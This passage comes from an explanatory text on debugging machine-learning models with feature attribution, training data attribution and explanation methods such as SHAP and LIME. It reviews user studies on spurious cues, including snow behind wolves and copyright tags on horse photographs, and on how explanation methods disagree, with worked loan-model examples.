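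The experienced practitioners in Balayn and colleagues' 2023 interviews started with the model's structure and simple statistics, such as the number of images in each class, then turned to how the data was processed and the training settings. They examined the content of the photographs only as a last resort, and one said, "Looking at the images is the last step." Less experienced participants started with the data, partly because they knew less about how to change a vision model.

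The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Many of the faults that Nguyen and colleagues heard about, such as missing values, are easy to find in a table. One query finds every loan of more than 40 years, but to find every woodpecker with a cactus behind it, somebody has to look at the photographs or label what is in them. A vision developer may therefore reasonably try checks that take less work first.

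Feature attribution helps only indirectly with faulty training data. It can show that a loan's duration affected the prediction, but not which training loans led the model to associate long durations with risk.

Sometimes the cause of a wrong prediction is in the training data rather than the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier trained to distinguish sheep from cows, with a red patch added to the training photographs of sheep. The classifier learned to rely on the patch, so it often mistook sheep without one for cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the reason, because the misclassified photograph contained no patch to highlight. The paper's method found the training photograph that had most influenced the error, then marked the pixels responsible, which were mainly those of the red patch.

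### Tracing an error to its training examples

The sheep experiment combined feature attribution with training data attribution. As a formula, the standard score that Nguyen and colleagues give for a training example z, on a test case with input x and correct answer y, is:

τ(z) = L( f₋z(x), y ) − L( f(x), y )

Here f is the original model, f₋z is the model retrained without the training example z, and L is the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is. A negative score means the model does better on this test case without z.

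Suppose the loan applicant's record was right after all, and the fault is in the training data, where somebody entered the lengths of 40 short, risky loans in days. A common loss for a customer who repaid is −ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted risk of default. At a risk of 0.70, the loss is 1.20. If removing one of the 40 loans lowers the risk to 0.69, the loss falls to 1.17 and that loan's score is −0.03. If removing all 40 lowers the risk to 0.20, the loss falls to 0.22 and the group's score is −0.98.

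No single loan looks important, although the loans together cause most of the error. If random variation between training runs also moves the prediction by 0.01 or 0.02, the individual scores are meaningless. Nguyen and colleagues note that earlier researchers had raised this objection to removing one example at a time from a neural network's training data.

Computing the scores exactly would also take a lot of computation, because with 10,000 training loans the developer would have to retrain the model 10,000 times. Most methods therefore estimate the effect without retraining. Influence functions, the method used for the car insurance explanations in Bhatt and colleagues' study, estimate it from the model's gradients.

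None of the ten people Nguyen and colleagues interviewed had heard of training data attribution. Between June and August 2024, the researchers surveyed 31 people with experience building models to find out what developers might want from it. Somewhat more of them worked in industry than in academia.

The participants imagined working for a company that made a bird-recognition app and for one that made a credit-scoring app. In each scenario, they saw a wrong prediction next to training examples that might explain it. They could change how the tool chose the examples:

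| Setting | Options | Share of answers in both scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| What to do with an example | Remove it / change its label / give it ten times the weight | 38% / 23% / 39% |
| How to measure the effect | Loss / probability of the correct class / probability of the predicted class | 48% / 26% / 26% |
| How many examples to show | One to ten | 64% chose ten; nobody chose one or two |

Only the preference for ten examples was statistically significant. Participants chose ten in 20 of 30 answers about birds and 19 of 31 about credit. Ten was the most they could choose, so some may have wanted more, although others warned that a group should be small enough to "keep the analysis manageable". Participants said a group gave them a better overview of the error and let them check their hypothesis.

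No participant chose the combination that most research has studied, which is removing a single example and measuring the effect on the loss. The action they preferred depended on what they thought had gone wrong. A participant who suspected that the training photographs lacked variety wanted to add more, so a tool that only ranks examples for removal would have been of little use.

The survey measured preferences, not success at debugging. Nobody had to find a known fault, and some participants tried every setting and submitted whichever improved the model most. The interface was also unfamiliar to participants. The survey is still good evidence against the assumption that developers want to see the single most influential example, because the result was lopsided in both scenarios.

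### From one error to many

A few participants in the survey wanted to group the wrong predictions as well as the training examples. One error may come from a wider problem, and looking at similar errors together can show how far that problem extends. It also keeps the developer from mistaking a one-off error for a pattern.

In Balayn and colleagues' 2022 bird study, some participants formed a hypothesis from very few photographs, did not check it further and proposed corrections for faults that didn't exist. One participant decided early on that the model relied too much on colour for most species, then looked at other species for confirmation. This participant did not ask which colours or birds caused trouble, or search for other faults.

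Rare errors are particularly hard to interpret. The model had mistaken a single lesser goldfinch for a hairy woodpecker, and only two participants, both very experienced, suggested a plausible cause. The others pointed out that they had no similar errors to compare it with. A developer in this position can create comparisons by editing the photograph, for example by replacing the background or changing the brightness, and running the model on each version.

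When there are many errors, software can help sort them. SpRAy, a method for finding unusual model behaviour, groups similar heatmaps, and researchers used it to discover that a model recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. But *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that a person still has to decide whether an unusual group reflects a fault or a sound strategy. In the experiments for *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, SpRAy did not reliably find spurious cues, especially when they appeared together with the object.

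Other tools describe groups of errors in words. *HiBug2* (2025) looks for attributes that misclassified images share. All four practitioners who tried it preferred it to an earlier version on every measure, but four people's preferences are weak evidence that it finds more faults.

A developer can also check a suspected cue by counting errors. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a test for text classifiers that uses examples in which the cue is present but points to the wrong answer. Suppose a few misclassified posts contain exclamation marks, and the developer suspects that the model treats them as a sign of hockey. The developer collects posts that aren't about hockey and compares how often the model labels them "hockey" with and without an exclamation mark.

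If the model makes this mistake on 30 of 200 posts with the mark and 40 of 800 without it, the rates are 15% and 5%. The usual test for a difference between two proportions gives a z-score of about 5, far more than chance would normally produce. If the counts were 3 of 20 and 4 of 80, the rates would be the same, but the z-score would be only about 1.6, below the usual threshold for significance. The developer would then need more posts before changing the training data.

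## Checking whether the model's reasoning makes sense

Per-example debugging usually starts from an error, so developers can miss predictions that are right for a bad reason. For example, a bird classifier might recognise woodpeckers by the cactus behind them. Checking the model's reasoning on correct predictions as well as wrong ones can catch such cases.

### The steps of a check

Suppose the bank is about to launch a new version of its loan model that uses more features. Before looking at any charts, the developer and a loan officer list which features should matter and in which direction. The developer then computes SHAP values for 1,000 applicants from the test set, ranks the features by the average size of their contributions, and compares the results with the list.

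| Feature | Written expectation | What the charts show |
|---|---|---|
| Loan duration | Strong; longer loans raise the risk | Strongest; longer loans raise the risk |
| Debt | Strong; more debt raises the risk | Second; more debt raises the risk |
| Application number | No effect | Third; low numbers raise the risk |
| Earlier loans at this bank | Weak; more loans raise the risk | Fourth; more loans lower the risk |

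The developer checks the application numbers and finds that the bank loaded its old defaulted loans into the database first, so low numbers were associated with default in the training data. New applicants will all have high numbers, so the model would underestimate their risk. It did well on the test set only because those applicants came from the same database. The loan officer can explain why the model's treatment of earlier loans didn't match what was expected. The bank gives a second loan only to customers who repaid the first, so the written expectation was wrong, not the model.

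A ranking over 1,000 applicants can hide a feature that matters a great deal to a few of them, so the developer should also look at individual charts. Nobody has time to read 1,000, and a random handful may all show the same thing. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed choosing charts that cover as many important features as possible. If Wᵢⱼ is the weight of feature j in the explanation of prediction i, the feature's importance is

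Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| )

The value of a set of charts is the sum of Iⱼ over every feature that appears in at least one of them. Take five applicants whose charts each show two features, with all weights equal to 1:

| Applicant | Duration | Debt | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Importance** | **2** | **1.73** | **1.41** | **1** |

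The procedure starts with the most valuable chart, which is A at 3.73 (tied with B and D). It then adds the chart that raises the total most, which is E, adding 2.41. C would add 1.41, and B and D would add nothing. Together, A and E show the developer all four features, including the postcode, which a random pair would probably have missed. Choosing charts one at a time this way always achieves at least 63% of the best possible value.

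### Wolves in snow

In the best-known test of whether people can check a model's reasoning, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and in the other two the classifier misidentified a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions and answered again.

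| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the test was easy. Anyone can recognise snow, and both of the classifier's errors suggested that it was relying on snow. The students were also looking at the photographs for the second time, and no comparison group looked twice without explanations. They never saw a classifier that relied on sensible features, so the result does not show whether LIME's explanations would have lowered their trust in that too.

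Another experiment in the paper did include a better model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. For one, they first removed many of the words that would not help classify other texts. They then tested both on web pages about religion.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
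| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

In one experiment, crowdworkers saw explanations from two classifiers, side by side, for six posts and guessed which classifier would do better in the real world. The worse classifier had the higher score on the ordinary test, so a developer relying on that score would have chosen it. The crowdworkers were good at picking the better one in every version of the experiment, each with 100 people, and did better still when the researchers chose the posts by coverage instead of at random. However, they only had to rank two models, whereas a developer normally has one and has to decide whether it is good enough.

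### A horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a cue that nobody planted. Researchers use the name "Clever Hans" for models that reach the right answer through a spurious cue, after a horse that became famous around 1900 for seeming to count but was responding to its questioners' body language.

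Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models using PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically, and the other was a neural network already trained on a larger collection. The two were almost equally good at finding horses. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.5 out of 100 and the neural network 81.6 on average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the right photographs first.

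The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction's score backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. The pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the horse pictures in particular were very often watermarked. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, the flaw had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

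The researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled it "horse". These edits are better evidence than the heatmap because they show directly that the tag changes the classifier's prediction.

The researchers also turned the check into a number that a developer can compute for thousands of images:

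μ = (average relevance per pixel outside the object) / (average relevance per pixel inside it)

The ratio μ compares positive pixel relevance outside and inside an object's bounding box, so it requires images in which someone has drawn these boxes. A high μ means that the model relies on the surroundings. The Fisher vector classifier had a high μ for boats, which it recognised by the water. It classified a picture of a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

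The researchers' SpRAy method sorted the classifier's horse heatmaps into four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other signs of show jumping, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network whose reasoning on horses had looked sensible. The researchers had padded the edges of photographs to make them square, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from this padding, which was mostly plain blue around them. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object by eye.

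### Cues that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a cue that the developer does not already suspect. Using hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs, they added a hospital tag, stripes or a background blur to the training images of a single class.

To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they added it to images the model had placed in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They classed a model as defective if more than 85% of predictions switched, and as sound if fewer than 10% did for any of the cues. They then compared heatmaps from four gradient methods, using the similarity score from their earlier debugging tests. By their rule of thumb, a score of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything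 above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range across the four methods for the hospital tag.

| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective model, image with tag: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Sound model, image with tag: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Image without tag: similarity between the two models' maps | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

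When an image contained the tag, the defective model's heatmaps usually highlighted it, but so did the sound model's, even though that model ignored the tag. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the map of the tag slightly better for the sound model (0.76) than for the defective one (0.71). A developer who saw the tag highlighted could not have known which model was defective, and might have tried to repair the sound one.

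When the image had no tag, three of the four methods produced only weakly similar heatmaps for the two models. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal an unknown cue. The similarity scores alone don't establish this, because weak similarity means the defect changed the maps. The conclusion is still reasonable in practice, because a developer rarely has a sound model to compare with, and a heatmap of an image without a tag can't point to the tag.

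None of the methods reliably revealed the background blur, even when the researchers knew it was there. Such cues are a problem in practice. The paper mentions a hip-fracture detection model that relied on the type of X-ray scanner, and the review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists scanner properties and hospital identifiers among the shortcuts found in medical imaging.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate a dog classifier from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). They warned only some participants about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

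| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People who saw heatmaps rated the defective model 3 instead of 4, but 3 is neutral, and a neutral reviewer may not stop a launch. The training examples made people equally unsure about both models. Only concept scores led people to reject the defective model, and only after a warning. These scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept that the developer defines, so somebody has to think of the cue first.

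*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task and argues that some may be effective at detecting unknown cues. But even if an explanation contains a trace of the cue, a person still has to notice it.

A surprising heatmap can also be accurate without revealing a fault in the model. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that played a pinball video game better than people do, and its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the table so that the ball kept rolling over a high-scoring switch. This works very well in the video game, but a real pinball machine would end the player's turn for it. Whether the model is sound therefore depends on where its owner plans to use it.

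### What data scientists missed

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use explanations to check a model. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built these problems into an exercise and watched 11 people from a large technology company attempt it.

Each participant received a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP to explain a gradient-boosted tree model. The other six had a generalised additive model, or GAM, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and therefore needs no post-hoc explanation. Everyone had a printed tutorial. The researchers counted a problem as found if a participant showed any confusion or suspicion about it or wanted to test further.

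| Problem | How the researchers built it in | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced the age of 10% of high earners with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary groups | Sorted weekly working hours into four arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
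| Outdated data | Asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

The question about 1994 data nearly gives away its answer, and the 20 misclassified people limited what anyone could conclude but were not a fault in the data. Excluding these two leaves four planted data faults. Eleven people looked for them and found one each on average, for a total of 11 out of a possible 44.

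Participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7, but some accepted faulty results. One noticed that an age of 38 seemed to raise income more than any other and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart had exposed a fault in the data, but the participant took it as a fact about income. Another ran a separate statistical test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP and concluded that nothing was wrong. The test was bound to agree, because both used the same corrupted data. Some participants trusted SHAP because it was popular, and one reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

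Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less confident in the explanations and considered the model just as ready for deployment. Few people in any group wrote that something looked suspicious. One participant used a rearranged SHAP chart to explain why a married, white, college-educated person would have a high income, and said that this made sense.

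Across all the groups, 18.3% of participants gave the model a low rating for deployment and 14.2% were neutral. The remaining two-thirds or so thought it was more or less ready. Many relied on intuition or the accuracy figures. Those who objected often had good reasons. One, for example, asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?"

Most participants could not say what the charts measured. The researchers asked them to describe the axis that shows each feature's score:

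| Description of the score axis | Single prediction | One feature's effect | Overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

People often mistakenly thought the axis showed the model's prediction or the person's actual income group. These percentages may exaggerate the problem, because someone who copies the words "SHAP value" may understand them. But people also did worse with SHAP than with the GAM on multiple-choice questions about the charts, and found SHAP more tiring.

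People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Experience was only weakly linked to confidence, however. Its correlation with confidence in the explanations was −0.17, although the paper describes this as strong.

Most participants in the observed exercise did not know the census data, so they had few expectations to compare with the charts. A bank's developer who has worked with the same columns for years might do better. Because every participant had either SHAP or a GAM, the study can't show whether they would have found more or fewer faults without these tools.

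### Adding a group without explanations

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, filled this gap for the fault with missing ages. They created many versions of the census data, some with the fault and some without, and trained a model on each. They trained a second program to detect the fault from the models' predictions, with or without explanations. If even this program can't learn to detect the fault when given an explanation, the explanation probably doesn't contain the necessary information.

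Chen and colleagues also gave the task to 80 crowdworkers, 20 for each type of information. The crowdworkers practised on 15 examples with feedback, then judged 15 more without it. They saw scatter plots covering 1,000 people from each dataset.

| Information shown | Program, 10 people | Program, 1,000 people | Crowdworkers, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 57.4% | 67.3% | 40.7% |
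| Predictions and LIME | 56.9% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Predictions and GAM | 87.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| Predictions and SHAP | 84.0% | 100% | 67.4% |

SHAP clearly helped. The crowdworkers who had it were right 27 percentage points more often than those who saw only predictions, although this difference slightly overstates the benefit because the second group did so badly. If half the datasets were faulty, that group would have done better by guessing at random, which would have scored 50%. The program's perfect score shows that the SHAP values contained the answer, but the crowdworkers who had them still got a third of the cases wrong.

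LIME may have done badly because its default bins would hide a spike at exactly 38, though the paper does not give this reason.

These results are consistent with those of Kaur and colleagues. Chen and colleagues' crowdworkers knew which fault to look for and had practised recognising it, whereas Kaur and colleagues' data scientists had to realise for themselves that a spike at 38 was a fault. SHAP seems to be much more useful for confirming a suspected fault than for revealing an unsuspected one. Adebayo and colleagues found the same with heatmaps of visible cues.

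People may react to the mere presence of a chart, which weakens comparisons with a group that sees no explanation. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter therefore gave one group random scores as a placebo in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020). Their 796 crowdworkers saw explanations for two models that predicted Airbnb prices and chose the model they thought would be more accurate in the real world. With one set of features, people who saw SHAP explanations were right 52.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% for those who saw the placebo. With a larger set that included categorical features, the figures were 69.5% and 60.2%.

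The placebo group did better than chance on the larger set even though its charts contained no information. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people chose the model with the smaller error on the example shown, which was the right answer in six cases out of ten. Without the placebo group, readers might have credited SHAP with all of the 69.5%.

### From "the model uses this" to "this causes that"

The participant who accepted the spike at age 38 assumed that a pattern in the model's predictions was also true of the world. This mistake is easy to make with SHAP, because a feature's contribution to a prediction looks like its effect on the real outcome.

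Even within the model, a SHAP value does not measure the effect of changing a feature. In the loan example, an applicant with less debt than average gets a negative contribution for debt, but more debt would raise the predicted risk. Chen and colleagues asked another 80 crowdworkers whether increasing a certain feature would increase a prediction. They were right 69.4% of the time with LIME, which estimates slopes, and 41.4% of the time with SHAP, no better than the 48.6% for those who had no explanation.

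Going from conclusions about the model to conclusions about the world is a larger step. Suppose 200 of a bank's 1,000 borrowers are in financial trouble. Of these, 60% default and 50% call the bank's helpline. Of the other 800, 10% default and 5% call. Calling does not affect anyone's ability to repay.

| | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the helpline | 140 | 64 | 46% |
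| Did not call | 860 | 136 | 16% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **200** | **20%** |

A model whose only input is whether a borrower called the helpline will correctly predict a default risk of 0.46 for callers. SHAP will attribute +0.26 to the call, the difference from the average risk of 0.20. That explanation is faithful to the model, but closing the helpline would not prevent any defaults.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. It counted 77 (42.5%) that treated the explanations as evidence about the world. Typical examples were claiming that a positive SHAP value shows a "facilitative effect" on the outcome and advising policymakers based on a ranking of features. The rate was much lower in leading journals, at 9 of 56 papers. The review covered researchers rather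 than model developers, but the developers who hoped to learn why products fail or customers leave were also treating explanations as evidence about the world.

Wang and colleagues also tested how often the step leads to a wrong answer. They simulated 81 datasets in which they knew the true effect of every feature, trained an accurate model on each, and compared SHAP and LIME explanations of the model with the true effects. On average, both methods recovered the direction and relative strength of the effects well. But on the worst datasets, LIME identified the direction little better than chance, and the correlation between SHAP's ranking of the features and the true ranking fell to about 0.5. Correlation between features was the data property that contributed most to such failures.

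Real data should be even harder than the simulations. In the simulations, the features in the table produced the outcome, but the bank's table has no column for financial trouble.

Part of the problem is that similarly accurate models can use different features. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues took the ten best models, whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another. In one dataset, the feature that ranked first in one model ranked eleventh of 20 in another. Where SHAP's rankings agreed across the ten models, they tended to match the true ranking (a correlation of 0.79), so developers can treat disagreement as a warning sign. Agreement was less strongly correlated with SHAP getting the directions of the features' effects right (0.33). Comparing models would not have exposed the helpline error, because every accurate model would use the calls.

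Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods. For instance, the bank could offer extra help to a random half of the borrowers who call, then compare default rates between the two halves.

### Making a check informative

Checking a model's reasoning is informative only if a faulty model would probably have produced a different chart. Suppose one new model in five has a serious hidden fault, and reviewers find the charts plausible for 90% of sound models and 60% of faulty ones. Of 100 models, 72 sound and 12 faulty ones will pass, so a pass lowers the chance of a fault only from 20% to 14% (12/84). If reviewers passed just 10% of the faulty models, a pass would lower it to about 3% (2/74).

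Writing the expectations down first makes it harder to explain away a surprise. If the loan officer has written "no effect" next to the application number, a strong effect is a mismatch, even if a reason for it comes to mind later. Someone who sees the chart first can easily think of a reason early applicants might be riskier. Kaur and colleagues' participants did this with age and marital status, although the study didn't test whether written expectations would have stopped them. The list should include features that ought not to matter, because spurious cues are usually among them.

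Developers can plant a fault in a model to test whether a reviewer would detect it from the explanations. The developer copies the training data, corrupts one column or adds a visible tag to one class of images, trains a model on the result, and gives its explanation charts to a colleague who doesn't know what has changed. The colleague should also receive charts from a sound model, because a reviewer who objects to everything would otherwise appear to pass the test. This tests both the explanation method and the person reading its output, whereas a randomisation test examines only the method. It requires extra training runs, and detecting a visible tag is weak evidence that the reviewer would detect a less obvious fault, such as a blur.

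A developer who suspects that the model relies on a particular feature can test this by changing that feature in the inputs. Adebayo and colleagues' method for testing a suspected tag doesn't require a heatmap. The developer adds the tag to 200 images from other classes and counts how many predictions switch. If 180 do, the model relies on the tag. If five do, the bright patch on the heatmap was probably a false alarm. For the loan model, the developer can shuffle the application numbers among the test applicants and measure how much the accuracy falls.

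To use these interventions, the developer must already suspect a specific fault. To look for faults nobody has thought of, the developer can test the model on data from a different source, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they moved from newsgroup posts to web pages. The original classifier's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 57.3%, which revealed a serious problem without any need to explain the model's predictions. LIME could then help find the words responsible.

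## When explanations disagree or fail to track the model

A developer who runs SHAP and LIME on the same prediction may get two different rankings of the features. Both rankings can be correct, because the methods measure different things. SHAP divides the difference between this prediction and the average prediction among the features, while LIME, with a narrow neighbourhood, estimates how the prediction would change if a feature changed slightly.

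Suppose the bank tries a simpler model that adds up three separate effects. Each month of duration adds 0.005 to the predicted risk, each 1,000 of income subtracts 0.004, and each 1,000 of debt adds 0.01, up to a debt of 20,000. The average customer has a 24-month loan and an income of 50,000. The average risk is 0.30, of which debt contributes 0.10. A new applicant asks for 60 months, owes 40,000 and earns 45,000, and the model predicts a risk of 0.60.

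| Feature | SHAP: difference from the average | LIME: effect of a typical increase |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| Debt | +0.10 | 0 |
| Income | +0.02 | −0.04 |

The LIME column assumes the developer has turned off binning. A typical increase is one standard deviation, which is 12 months of duration or 10,000 of income here.

SHAP and LIME both rank duration first, but SHAP puts debt second and income third, while LIME reverses them. Debt helps explain why this applicant is riskier than the average customer, but slightly more or less of it would not change the predicted risk. Income has opposite signs in the two explanations because the applicant's below-average income raises the risk, while earning more would lower it.

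*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found the same difference in an experiment that grouped ages into bins and recomputed the explanations. When binning changed a prediction, SHAP's score for age tended to change with it, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.76. The correlation for LIME was only about 0.10. A weak correlation would make sense if LIME measures a slope, because the constant term of its linear model can absorb a shift in the overall level of the prediction.

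### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |topₖ(A) ∩ topₖ(B)| / k

Here topₖ(A) is the set of the k features with the largest absolute scores in explanation A. For k = 2, SHAP's set is duration and debt, and LIME's is duration and income. The two sets share one feature out of two, so the agreement is 0.5.

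This is one of six measures that Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) defined in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Applied to the loan example, they give:

| Measure | What counts as agreement | Top two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Same feature in both sets | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | Same feature in the same position | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Same feature with the same sign | 0.50 | 0.33 |
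| Signed rank agreement | Same feature, position and sign | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Similar order overall | – | 0.50 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Same order within a pair of features | – | 0.67 |

The results depend heavily on k, the number of top features compared, because feature agreement is always 1 when k includes every feature. Rank agreement can be too strict for long lists. If two explanations are identical except that one puts an extra word at the top, every other word moves down a place and rank agreement falls to zero.

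### How often explanations disagree

Krishna and colleagues based these measures on interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all of whom regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said the methods often disagreed. Twenty-one counted different top features as a disagreement, 19 counted different signs and 18 counted a different order. Only one thought the raw scores from different methods were comparable.

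The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, and gradient × input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. They used two tables, one with seven features for 4,937 criminal defendants (COMPAS) and one with 20 features for 1,000 loan applicants (German Credit), as well as collections of news sentences and photographs. They took enough samples for each method's output to settle, so random variation should explain little of the disagreement.

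On the COMPAS data, the gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed well with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This fits the loan example, because the gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two methods estimate contributions relative to a reference input.

Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS, and stronger still on text. In most comparisons on the news sentences, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 positions held the same word. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.001 for Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

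Some of the agreement scores are high partly because the dataset has few features. For COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues compared each explanation's top five features out of only seven. Any two sets of five must share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average 0.71.

### How people choose between explanations

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people (24 according to the paper's introduction), 13 from universities and 12 from industry, pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions. Participants saw five pairs each and said which explanation they would rely on. They considered 68% of the pairs mostly or completely in disagreement, but the researchers had picked the pairs to show different levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how often explanations conflict at work.

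When participants saw a disagreement involving KernelSHAP, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time. They chose gradient × input only 7.0% of the time. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and nearly a third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. In 23% of cases, they said LIME or SHAP suited tabular data.

Choosing between explanations by intuition defeats the purpose of using them to check a model's reasoning. One participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and thought this might be a sign of biased data. A developer who chose whichever explanation looked more reasonable would dismiss that warning.

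Fourteen participants had seen explanations disagree in their own work. Seven of them resolved the disagreements with personal rules of thumb, five knew no way to resolve them, and two used a measure such as faithfulness. The paper's statement that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

A more useful response is to investigate the disagreement. *XALIGN* (2026) compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME and recommends doing this wherever they differ, since the cause may be interacting features or a lack of data in that region. It treats agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods are closely related, as TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP are, because they can share a mistake. If developers train the model to make its explanations agree, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023)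 proposes, agreement is no longer independent evidence of robustness.

### Scrambling the model

Two explanations can agree even when neither describes the model. The randomisation test described earlier checks an explanation against the model by scrambling the model's weights or training labels and seeing whether the heatmaps change. Adebayo and colleagues also scrambled one layer at a time, leaving the others intact. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the main test, produced nearly the same heatmaps whichever layer they scrambled. They measured the change partly with SSIM, which compares local patterns of light and dark in two images.

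With integrated gradients, the shape of the bird remained visible after the scrambling. The reason is easier to see in a related method, gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by its gradient. Suppose four pixels have brightnesses of 0, 0, 1 and 1. If the trained model's gradients are 3, −2, 2 and −1, the scores are 0, 0, 2 and −1. If scrambling changes the gradients to −1, 4, −2 and 3, the scores become 0, 0, −2 and 3. Both nonzero scores have changed sign, but a heatmap that shows only the size of the scores still highlights the same two pixels, because its pattern comes largely from the image itself.

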